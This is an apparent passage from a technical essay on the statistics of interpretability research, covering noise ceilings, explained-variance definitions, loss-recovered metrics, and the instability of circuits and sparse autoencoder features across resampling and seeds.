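Every experiment described here began with someone deciding what to change and what to measure. Mueller and colleagues point out that interpretability studies often leave their basic causal units undefined. Some critics also argue that the choice of variables is subjective, and that causal methods can't check it because the variables must be chosen before the methods can be applied. The question of whether obesity shortens life raises a similar problem. Diet, surgery and serious illness all reduce weight but affect survival differently, so the answer depends on how the weight is lost. Likewise, an attention head might make a model more "truthful" if that means stating correct facts, but not if it means admitting uncertainty.

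Joshi and colleagues accept that what researchers can discover depends on the interactions available to them. A magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, so you need a magnet to tell them apart. But the difference is real, and anyone with a magnet can find it. Similarly, a person chooses to ask about parameter names, but that choice doesn't determine whether renaming the parameters reduces Gemma's errors.

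One reason to prefer some variables to others in an explanation is that they are more useful. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, measure the quality of an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of the listener's actions. Suppose someone wants Gemma to give the right range and can either rename the parameters or remove the surrounding program. Renaming works about 97% of the time and removing the program about 7%, so choosing between them at random works about 52% of the time. An explanation that identifies the names as the cause raises this to about 97%, a gain of 45 points.

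The objection is right that a precise measurement can still be of the wrong thing. CHIVE's question about `randomNum` counts a response as free of the error if it gives the correct range or no range at all. An edit that merely made Gemma stop mentioning the range would therefore appear to fix the mistake. Reading the 30 responses would reveal this, but calculating standard errors would not.

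## How much of a behaviour is noise?

Whether variation counts as noise depends on what an explanation is supposed to predict, and from what information. When Gemma misreads `randomNum` in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt, an explanation based on the parameter names does not have to explain why the other four avoided the mistake, because the difference came from random token sampling. But if those four happened to begin with a worked example, someone who had read the first few lines of each response could have predicted which ones would be right.

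### Where the variation comes from

*Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes four sources of randomness that affect nearly every trained network. The training data are noisy, because photographs can be blurred or mislabelled and a writer's choice of words can depend on moods and distractions that no model could reconstruct. The data are also a finite sample, so a network trained on a different million photographs of cats would have learned slightly different things. Finally, the network starts from random weights and sees its examples in a random order.

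The last of the four is approximation. A network often can't compute the ideal function for a task exactly. Many networks, for example, can represent a curve only as a chain of straight segments. Four segments of equal width joining points on the curve x² between 0 and 1 miss it by up to 1/64. More segments would shrink this error, but more data or longer training could never remove it.

Vaintrob's list leaves out the random sampling of outputs, which is part of the system around the network. The table below adds sampling. For each source of noise, it also gives one question that an explanation can answer without covering that source and one that requires covering it.

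| Source of variation | An explanation can leave it out when asking | It has to cover it when asking |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data | What general rule did the network learn? | Why does it repeat one particular error? |
| Finite training sample | How does this network work? | Would a new sample of data lead to the same behaviour? |
| Training randomness | How does this network work? | Do networks trained this way usually behave like this? |
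| Imperfect approximation | Which algorithm does the network approximate? | When does the network get it wrong? |
| Random sampling of outputs | How does the chance of a yes depend on the prompt? | How much will the answers to one prompt vary? |

When researchers run the same prompt again, only the sampling of outputs varies, because the weights are fixed after training. If a model learned from a wrong label that whales are fish, that error may appear in every run. Repeating a prompt measures the sampling noise, but researchers have to train several networks from different starting weights to measure the effect of training randomness.

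Vaintrob accepts a general margin of error that covers all the sources, instead of a separate measurement of each. He objects when researchers carefully estimate the error from one source and forget that another may be larger. His example is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. It includes an elegant estimate of the error due to finite training data, and papers sometimes treat that error as the only one that matters.

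### The noise ceiling

Neuroscientists have the same problem, because a neuron responds differently each time an animal hears the same sound. Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, wanted to know how well a standard linear model explains the responses of cells in the auditory cortex. The usual measure is explained variance:

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the measured responses).

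No model can predict the noise, so no model can achieve a value of 1. Without knowing how much noise there is, we can't tell whether 0.3 is a poor result or close to the best possible.

The noise ceiling is the highest explained variance that any explanation could reach with the measurements at hand. We can derive it for a language model as follows. Researchers run each of many prompts k times and record the share of yeses. For prompt i, the measured rate is yᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's true probability of a yes and eᵢ is the sampling error. The error averages zero whatever pᵢ is, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add:

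variance of y = variance of p + the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k.

A perfect explanation would predict every pᵢ exactly. Its only errors would be the eᵢ, so its explained variance would be

noise ceiling = (variance of p) / (variance of y).

In an invented example, the observed variance across prompts is 0.050, of which 0.016 is sampling error. The ceiling on explained variance is therefore 0.034/0.050, or 0.68. An explanation with an explained variance of 0.51 covers 0.51/0.68, or 75%, of what any explanation could cover, even though it seems to miss half of the behaviour. The gap of 0.17 between its score and the ceiling is real variation that the researchers have yet to explain.

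These figures apply to a model that outputs "yes" 74% of the time overall, with ten runs per prompt. Changing the number of runs changes the ceiling, even when the model and the explanation stay the same.

| Runs per prompt | Sampling variance | Noise ceiling | Explained variance of the same explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.004 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
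| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

An explained variance of 0.13 in one study can therefore be as good as 0.72 in another. This is why the formula in *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* includes the number of times volunteers saw each picture, which was three.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeats

Researchers usually don't know the true probabilities, so they have to estimate the sampling error. Sahani and Linden's method compares two variances. After N repeats, the variance of the averaged responses contains the signal plus 1/N of the noise, while the variance of single responses contains the signal plus all of the noise. Solving for the signal gives

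signal variance = (N × variance of the averages − variance of single responses) / (N − 1).

In the example, single runs have a variance of 0.194, so the signal variance is (10 × 0.050 − 0.194)/9 = 0.034, as it should be.

*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways of estimating the ceiling for brain scans. One is to split the repeats into two halves, calculate the correlation r between them, and correct it to 2r/(1 + r), because each half contains only half the repeats. In our example, with five runs in each half, the correlation is 0.52 and the corrected value is 0.68.

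Without the correction, a researcher would set the ceiling too low and overrate the explanation. Comparing a correlation with a ceiling for explained variance has the same effect. The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the ceiling for explained variance, which here is √0.68, or 0.82. A researcher who compared a correlation of 0.70 with a ceiling of 0.68 might conclude that nothing was left to explain, when the explanation covers 72% of the explainable variance.

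All these ceilings are estimates, and *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* points out that there is no guaranteed way to calculate one. They also account only for noise in the test data. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues assume unlimited data for fitting the model. In practice, an explanation of exactly the right form can fall short of the ceiling because researchers estimated its parameters from a small, noisy sample.

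A model fitted to noisy data picks up some of the noise, so its score is too high on the data used for fitting and too low on new data. Sahani and Linden used the two scores as upper and lower estimates and extrapolated both to a recording with no noise. They applied this method to 92 recordings from mice and rats that had heard the same minute of random chords 10 or 20 times. Linear models accounted for no more than 40% of the variation that depended on the sound. In simulated cells that were linear by design, the same analysis gave nearly 100%, so the method did not cause the low figure for real cells.

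### One researcher's noise, another's signal

Sahani and Linden acknowledge that a neuron's variability may reflect meaningful changes inside the animal. They count it as noise because their models predict the response from the sound alone. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, a review, describes later work that predicted responses better by also using recordings of the surrounding brain activity. Some of what had counted as noise became predictable, just as the first lines of a response might let us predict whether Gemma is about to make its mistake.

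The ceiling can also be lower than repeated runs suggest. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* calculates ceilings for models that predict which emotion people see in a face. It treats disagreement between people about the same face as noise, since the models use only the facial movements. Researchers could treat differences between networks trained from different starting weights the same way. Suppose the signal variance of 0.034 in our example consists of 0.024 that is common to all such networks and 0.010 that is specific to the one under study. An explanation of what this kind of training generally produces then has a ceiling of 0.024/0.050, or 0.48. The explanation that reached 0.51 must include something specific to this network.

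With language models, unlike neurons, researchers can often read the probability of an answer directly if it is a single token, which removes the sampling error and raises the ceiling to 1. Activations have no sampling error either, because they are identical every time the network processes the same text. If an autoencoder leaves 10% of their variance unexplained, measurement noise therefore can't be the reason. Engels and colleagues found that about half of the error vector is a linear function of the activations.

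### Two definitions of explained variance

To compare a score with a ceiling, we need to know how someone calculated the score. For activations, which are lists of numbers, two definitions are in use. Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and μ the average activation. The conventional definition adds up all the squared errors before dividing:

A = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − μ‖²).

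The other divides first, for each activation separately, and then takes the average:

B = 1 − average of (‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖²).

Suppose there are ten activations, eight at a squared distance of 1 from the average and two at a squared distance of 96. The reconstruction leaves an error of 0.5 on each of the eight and 6 on each of the two. Under definition A, the errors total 16 out of 200, so the explained variance is 92%. Under definition B, the unexplained share is 50% for eight activations and 6.25% for two, which averages about 41%, so the explained variance is 59%. The two distant activations dominate the score under A, while B gives every activation the same weight, however close to the average it is. An activation almost exactly at the average has a denominator near zero, so under B its unexplained share can be large enough to make the whole score meaningless.

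Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, learned of the difference from Josh Engels after publishing a weekend experiment. He wanted to know whether the high scores of sparse autoencoders show that activations really are sums of a few features. For comparison, he grouped the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's average. This seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which autoencoders matched only with more than 100 active features. But he had calculated his own scores with definition A and taken the autoencoders' scores from SAEBench, a public test suite that used definition B.

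When definition A was used throughout, clustering explained 72% to 87%, which was comparable to ordinary autoencoders and worse than better ones. Heimersheim concluded that this was not evidence for or against autoencoders. In his data, the values under the two definitions were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio differed between layers. It is therefore fairly safe to rank autoencoders from the same layer if the same definition is used for all of them, but not to compare figures from different papers.

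### Interpreting a network at a given precision

Researchers who want to explain a whole language model often measure success by loss instead of variance. They replace the model, or part of it, with their explanation and report the share of loss recovered relative to an untrained baseline, such as a network with random weights. Vaintrob uses an n-gram model to show how misleading this share can be. An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each token followed the previous two or three in a large collection of text. He argues that such a model recovers most of the loss of a state-of-the-art one. The figures below are invented to illustrate the point.

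| Predictor | Loss, in bits per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 16 | 0% |
| N-gram model | 6.5 | 73% |
| Small trained network | 4.5 | 88% |
| Large language model | 3 | 100% |

The 73% score overstates how well the n-gram model explains the large model. An n-gram model can't track an argument, or even the subject of a long sentence. Most of the 9.5 bits it recovers come from simple statistics, such as which tokens are common and which pairs go together. The 3.5 bits it misses mean that the large model typically gives the correct next token about 11 times as much probability as the n-gram model does, or about 10²¹ times as much over a sentence of 20 tokens.

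The share also depends on the baseline. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone might have a loss of 10 bits. Against that baseline, the n-gram model recovers 50%. A baseline that badly damages the network, such as setting a whole layer's activations to zero, raises the share instead and makes almost any replacement look good.

At the other extreme, an explanation that reproduced the model's loss exactly would have to include every accident of training. Vaintrob concludes that researchers can interpret a network only at some level of precision, and that they should state the level. He admits that this is a bit banal when put so generally, but choosing the right level is harder.

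An explanation of everything that lowers a network's training loss would be impractically long. Networks appear to need only a fraction of their capacity for general rules, and they can use the rest to memorise individual training examples, each of which lowers the loss slightly. Measuring loss on new text excludes most of these examples, but not all. If fans have posted a line from an obscure story a few dozen times, it will probably appear in both the training and test text. A circuit that memorises the line then counts as useful on new data, although it is much less general than one that handles Python comments.

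Vaintrob settles for loss on new text as a practical measure and suggests comparing an explanation's loss with the losses of weaker models. For example, knowing that an explanation of a large model predicts text as well as a model from two generations earlier would be informative. Bushnaq and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they reported "compute recovered" figures for their weight decomposition.

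### What an average loss can hide

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. Redwood Research scores the result by expected loss so that the explanation doesn't have to account for noise, such as the arbitrary outputs of a network with random weights. A noise ceiling wouldn't exclude this kind of noise, because a random network always gives the same output for the same input. Its ceiling is therefore 1, and all of its arbitrary variation counts as explainable.

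Using an average loss avoids this demand, but it can hide large changes in what the network does. Suppose a network outputs sin(x) on data for which the right answer is always 0. Its mean squared error over a full cycle is 1/2. If the swaps turn the output into cos(x), the mean squared error is still 1/2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. But the mean squared difference between the two curves is 1, twice the mean squared error of either.

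Redwood's researchers reply that the measure should fit the question. Someone who wants to know why the network outputs sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x), while someone who measures the distance from 0 is asking why the network does as badly as it does. The researchers also warn that an explanation can match every output and still be incomplete. Suppose two components each add 2 to an answer's score and a third subtracts 2. An explanation that mentions only one component adding 2 reproduces every output but omits the other two components, which cancel out.

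The case Redwood's researchers make against comparing outputs is weakest when the model's loss is high, because many different functions can have the same high loss. As the loss approaches zero, comparing losses and comparing outputs give increasingly similar results. Reporting both would take little extra work, and a large gap between them would show that the explanation gets the right average loss from the wrong outputs. The researchers call the percentage of loss recovered an aid for comparing losses and say it isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

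### Making the network worse on purpose

Vaintrob proposes choosing a level of precision by degrading the network and repeating the experiment. Almost any change to a trained network's weights will raise its loss, but he wants a change that removes the accidental details first and the general rules last. He suggests Langevin sampling, which starts from the trained weights and alternates steps that lower the loss with random steps. Larger random steps move the weights further and make the loss settle at a higher level. The researcher picks a loss level, takes one of the networks sampled at that level, and runs the original experiment on it.

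Random steps tend to destroy whatever takes many precisely set weights and contributes little. For instance, suppose a memorised quotation takes 100 bits to store and lowers the average loss by 0.00001, while a grammar rule takes 1,000 bits and lowers it by 0.1. The rule lowers the loss a thousand times as much per bit, so it should survive much more noise. If a circuit that researchers found in the original network is still there when the loss has risen considerably, it is probably a general part of how the network works, whereas a finding that disappears after slight degradation depended on details of that network.

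Degraded networks could also serve as a fair comparison for experiments that themselves damage the network. Vaintrob's example is patching late layers to show that a model has already gathered all the information from its context by then. Patching raises the loss, so it is hard to tell whether the claim is completely or only partly true. If the patched network had the same loss as a network at some level of degradation, he would accept the claim as true at that level. Equal loss seems too weak a test, since two networks can have equal losses for unrelated reasons, as with sin(x) and cos(x).

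In a comment on the post, Heimersheim asked why anyone should study the degraded network when the aim is to explain the original. Vaintrob compared it to studying hydrogen atoms by heating the gas until its molecules break up into atoms. A degraded network might likewise contain the circuit of interest with fewer small effects around it, so an explanation might account for all of the degraded network's loss. Heimersheim also doubted that there is a single most general network at a given loss. One network might keep a few very general circuits and a few memorised facts, while another keeps many moderately general circuits.

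Other commenters said that two networks sampled at the same loss may have lost different circuits, so one sample isn't enough. They also said that some abilities appear only once a model is large enough, and may not fade gradually as the model gets worse. Vaintrob agreed that circuits will probably decay more messily than the analogy suggests. In physics, the temperatures at which different forces matter are many orders of magnitude apart, and there is no reason to expect such gaps in a network.

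He too has doubts about using loss as the measure, and thinks better measures probably exist in many cases. Fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, changes the loss unpredictably. Some models can also lower their loss just by becoming more confident in their top answers, which has nothing to do with what they know. He says the method takes little compute, but his estimate is somewhere between fine-tuning a model and retraining it, which is little only for small models. The post suggests several experiments but reports no results from them, so it is still unknown whether the noise removes the right things first.

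### Bounds on what an explanation leaves out

All the measures so far are averages, so they can miss rare events. Suppose an explanation leaves out a feature that matters for only one prompt in 10,000, but completely changes the model's answer there. The omission barely affects the explained variance or the average loss. But if the answer to that prompt is dangerous, it may be the most important thing to know about the model.

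*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, 2026) proposes a research programme to put a limit on such effects. The programme borrows from renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to describe the same system at different resolutions. In a model of a magnet, for example, physicists can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with a single average atom and adjust the strength of the interactions so that the coarser model still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating this shows which details matter at large scales.

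For a network, the researcher would start with a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a cutoff, a behaviour to preserve and the largest acceptable error. The scale might resemble the way features split in autoencoders, where a broad "scientist" feature can divide into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when researchers enlarge the dictionary. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter to the behaviour, and a bound on the influence of the discarded features. Ideally, the bound would guarantee, for instance, that changing only the discarded features cannot move the model's refusal rate by more than one percentage point.

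Greenspan and colleagues call this property separation of scales and stress that many systems lack it. Small effects that usually cancel can still add up in the worst case, which also loosens the bounds in formal proofs. They concede that a probabilistic guarantee is more realistic than a strict one. They add that the approach could fail if the scale doesn't match how the network organises its features, or if the cutoff is in the wrong place. A feature might also be what physicists call dangerously irrelevant, which means that it shrinks at coarser resolutions but still has a definite effect on the large-scale behaviour.

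The evidence so far is preliminary. The programme's two main goals are a toy model that shows how features combine across scales and a general tool for real networks, and Greenspan and colleagues leave both to future work. They cite partial results by others, including theories of very wide networks and software that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy. They also rely on an analogy with image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, in which the amount of noise sets a natural scale. They expect rigorous separation of scales to hold at first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and say the guarantees may weaken in realistic networks.

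They suggest checking a candidate scale by disturbing only the discarded directions and measuring how much the behaviour changes. The result will depend heavily on how hard one searches for a disturbance that changes the behaviour, as it did when Bushnaq and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on their own weight decomposition.

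## Would the analysis give the same explanation twice?

Another 30 responses from Gemma to the `randomNum` prompt would probably contain a slightly different number of mistakes, but renaming the parameters would still remove most of them, so the explanation would stay the same. Conversely, GPT-2 computes exactly the same activations every time it processes a text, but two analyses of those activations can produce different circuits or features. A noise ceiling accounts only for variation in the behaviour. To measure how stable an explanation is, researchers have to change the data or their own choices and rerun the whole analysis.

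### A score, an average and a cut-off

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. They describe the network as a graph, in which edges connect components. For an edge e, an ordinary prompt x and an altered prompt x′, such as the same sentence with another name, the edge's causal score is

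S(e, x, x′) = (output on x with e patched from x′) − (output on x).

Researchers average each edge's scores over a set of prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. Each average is an estimate, with a standard error that depends on the number of prompts. Selecting edges this way discards the uncertainty, because each edge is either in the circuit or out of it.

Suppose one edge has an average effect of 1.00 and another 0.98, and each edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half its average. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the weaker edge will have the higher measured average about 39% of the time, so when there is room for only one more edge, the choice between these two is close to chance. An edge with an average of 0.60 would practically never overtake either of them. Instability therefore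 comes mostly from edges near the cut-off, and a network with many similar edges there will yield a different circuit from each sample.

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 possible edges, so scoring them all exactly on 100 prompts takes about 6.5 million runs of the network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the scores faster by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. This assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose that the output equals an activation a up to a limit of 1, and that patching lowers a from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the output is flat at a = 3, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives a score of 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over many steps between the two values, which gives the correct score, 1/3 × (−3) = −1. Averaging only the gradients at the two ends takes less computation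 but gives −1.5.

### Measuring the overlap between circuits

The Jaccard index is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 140 different edges, so the index is 60/140, or about 0.43. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 Small would share about 0.3 of an edge on average. To reach an index of 0.8, two circuits of equal size must share 89% of their edges.

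The index drops sharply when small circuits differ by even one edge, or when circuits differ in size. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 5/7, or 0.71. If a three-edge circuit lies entirely inside a twelve-edge one, the index is only 0.25, although the two circuits are compatible.

### How much do circuits change?

Méloux and colleagues first computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small on two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. The exact scores vary because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. Averaging over enough prompts can still give a precise estimate, but EAP's scores are noisier and need at least four times as many prompts for the same relative precision.

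The researchers then searched for whole circuits with EAP-IG on three tasks: choosing the right one of two names, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 Small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions. To imitate collecting another sample, the researchers used the bootstrap, which draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats. A typical resample contains about 63% of the original prompts. They repeated the full search on 100 resamples, and also tried newly generated datasets and, for two of the tasks, reworded prompts.

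The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, reworded prompts | Error, resampled prompts | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Years, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
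| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| Names, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| Verbs, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% | 77% |
| Verbs, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% | 74% |
| Verbs, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% | 6% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only GPT-2's circuit for verbs passes, and it has only one edge.

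Across the five cases with all three tests, the average overlap is 0.43 for resampled prompts, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts. It is doubtful that this shows, as the paper suggests, that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, because new prompts from the same source should cause about as much sampling variation as redrawing the old ones if the sets are equally large. The tests also probably differed in something besides the choice of prompts, since the error of Llama's circuits on the names task was 66% in one test and 15% in another.

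Several of these circuits also fail as explanations, regardless of their stability. On the verb task, Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least three-quarters of the prompts. The results for the years task are more informative, because circuits that matched the model on about 79% of prompts still had an average overlap of only 0.33 to 0.42. The paper concludes that stability gets worse in larger models. On the names task, GPT-2's circuits overlapped more than Llama's, but they also matched their model much better, so model size may not be the reason.

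Changing the method while keeping the data fixed had an even larger effect. On the years task in Llama-Instruct, a version of EAP-IG that averaged the scores and replaced activations with their means found a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 19%. Another version, which took the median score and used activations from altered prompts, found a circuit of 10 edges with an error of 20%. The two circuits shared three edges.

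Méloux and colleagues also added random noise to the numbers that represent each token in a prompt, at nine strengths between 0.01 and 5. The circuits for GPT-2 changed with the strength, and the overlap between them was most erratic around 0.2. This is partly because different strengths test different things, as the components that matter when a prompt is slightly distorted may not be the ones that matter when it is unreadable. The variation is still a problem when researchers publish a circuit without giving the noise strength.

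### Why circuits with little overlap can work equally well

On the names task in GPT-2, one method found 5 edges and another found 20. The two sets shared only one edge, but their errors were similar, at 10% and 11%. This can happen in at least three ways.

The edges that differ may hardly matter. If two 100-edge circuits share 60 edges that together contribute 3.6 to the right answer's score, and each remaining edge contributes 0.005, both circuits total 3.8, although their Jaccard index is 0.43. The network may also contain redundant parts, so that one circuit includes a head and the other its substitute. Finally, the test may be easy to pass. Circuit error counts only whether the final answer changes, so a circuit that gives the right name a probability of 0.51 can do as well as one that gives it 0.99.

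Some evidence supports the first explanation. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 while varying several choices at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while the fiftieth most common edge appeared in 49%. This looks like a small stable core with a changing periphery. The researchers acknowledge that the Jaccard index would not reveal such a core, because it weights every edge equally.

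In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) built one graph of influences between features for each prompt and pruned it in nine ways, changing only the thresholds for keeping features and edges. He deliberately combined loose thresholds for one with strict thresholds for the other, so the overlap between the resulting circuits shows how much the thresholds can matter, not how much they usually do. That overlap averaged 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. To find the core the circuits shared, he kept only the edges that survived every setting. This core was about 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined, but it retained 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

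Influence is an approximate score, so Parekh also patched the components of such circuits on 20 prompts. This shifted the output 57% as far as patching every component that had survived at least one setting. Patching an equal number of random components shifted it 20% as far. The prompts were short factual questions, and nobody has shown that more complicated behaviours have a similar core.

### Autoencoders that start from different random weights

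Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data with the same settings can give different results, because training starts from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They matched the features in each pair one to one to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its match was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) for both the direction used to detect the feature and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

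Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, and only 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. A researcher who trained a single autoencoder could have found this feature or missed it, depending on the seed.

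Earlier studies had found higher agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the earlier studies' smaller dictionaries and different design. They also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in the public collection Gemma Scope. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed probably made the features match better than they would have with different seeds.

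Later results support the idea that smaller dictionaries are more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), autoencoders with only 15 features, trained with five different seeds, shared 93.3% of their features on average. But a dictionary this small can only sort sentences into broad types.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov's team compared only the directions used for reconstruction.

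The rare features mattered less than the stable ones. They were active less often, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them barely reduced the explained variance, even when the researchers compensated for their lower activity by removing four times as many rare features as stable ones. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

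Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of one autoencoder occupy much the same region of activation space as those of another. A space can have many equally good sets of axes. In three dimensions, one autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The directions within each set are at right angles, and both sets cover the same space. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the matching rule counts none of the features as shared. The researchers reproduced this effect in artificial data, where features confined to a common plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while unrestricted ones reappeared almost every time. They caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same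 cause.

Stability partly depends on the autoencoder's design. With roughly 60 active features, a standard design with a smooth sparsity penalty left 0.3% of features unstable and explained 83% of the variance, while TopK left 10% unstable and explained 89%. A JumpReLU autoencoder with more active features improved on TopK in both respects, leaving 4% unstable and explaining 90%. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that recurred across runs, and after brief tuning it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties the direction that detects each feature to the direction that reconstructs it, which made dictionaries from different seeds more similar.

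### A circuit that survives changes to its data

Bootstrap tests reveal instability but do not remove it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modify the search so that small changes to the dataset provably have a limited effect on the result. They delete each example with a fixed probability p, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions. A component enters the certified circuit if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out.

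Suppose that someone replaces r examples in the dataset. All r of them disappear from a random subset with probability pʳ, and the original and edited datasets then leave exactly the same examples. The replacements can therefore change the share of runs that include a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ will stay above one half if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, which means r ≤ log(1.5 − τ)/log p.

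With τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one change when p = 0.6 and 59 changes when p = 0.99. Additions and deletions count as changes too. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the researchers estimate the shares from a limited number of runs.

On the names task in GPT-2, the certified circuit gave the correct answer on every test prompt with 13% of the edges, while the ordinary method took 30%. For an image classifier, the researchers repeated the procedure with 40 sets of random deletions, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.97 on average.

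The proof is weaker than the claim that the circuit "remains unchanged". It shows that most runs will still give the same decision, but that share could fall from 96% to 56% after one replacement when p = 0.6. The component would then miss the 95% threshold, and a second analysis would leave it out. The proof does exclude a reversal from certified in to certified out.

The largest guarantees also depend on using very little data in each run. The language tasks had 100 prompts for finding circuits, so with p = 0.99 a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs should keep none. Replacing 59 prompts has a limited effect largely because each run leaves out nearly all of them.

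The guarantee covers only the dataset. Another discovery method, type of ablation or circuit size could give a different certified circuit. The guarantee also doesn't make a circuit faithful to the network. On a set of difficult photographs, the full image classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so the circuits weren't reproducing the network's behaviour. They may still be useful classifiers, but the researchers tested each circuit only on images of the object it was supposed to recognise. A circuit that favoured "crocodile" for any image would have done well on crocodiles.

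### Does instability make an explanation false?

Suppose that either of two parts, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, and that one analysis finds A while another finds B. Both results are correct as evidence that a part is sufficient, but not as evidence that it is the only sufficient part. GPT-2's backup heads show that such redundancy is possible, but Méloux and colleagues do not show that their unstable circuits correspond to several real mechanisms. For GPT-2, the overlaps between circuits sometimes form separate clusters. Several distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but so could a few edges close to the cut-off. Whether the analysis would settle on one circuit given unlimited data is a separate question, about identifiability.

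Instability is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a particular list of edges or features is the one the network uses, but much weaker evidence against broader claims. Two autoencoders can disagree about individual features while agreeing about the space those features cover. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a related case in networks that solve physics equations. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found features with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, while a measure of how localised the features' causal effects are stayed stable when the physics network was retrained. The first result comes from varying the autoencoder's seed and the second from varying the physics network's seed, so they don't show directly that the measure is independent of the autoencoder.

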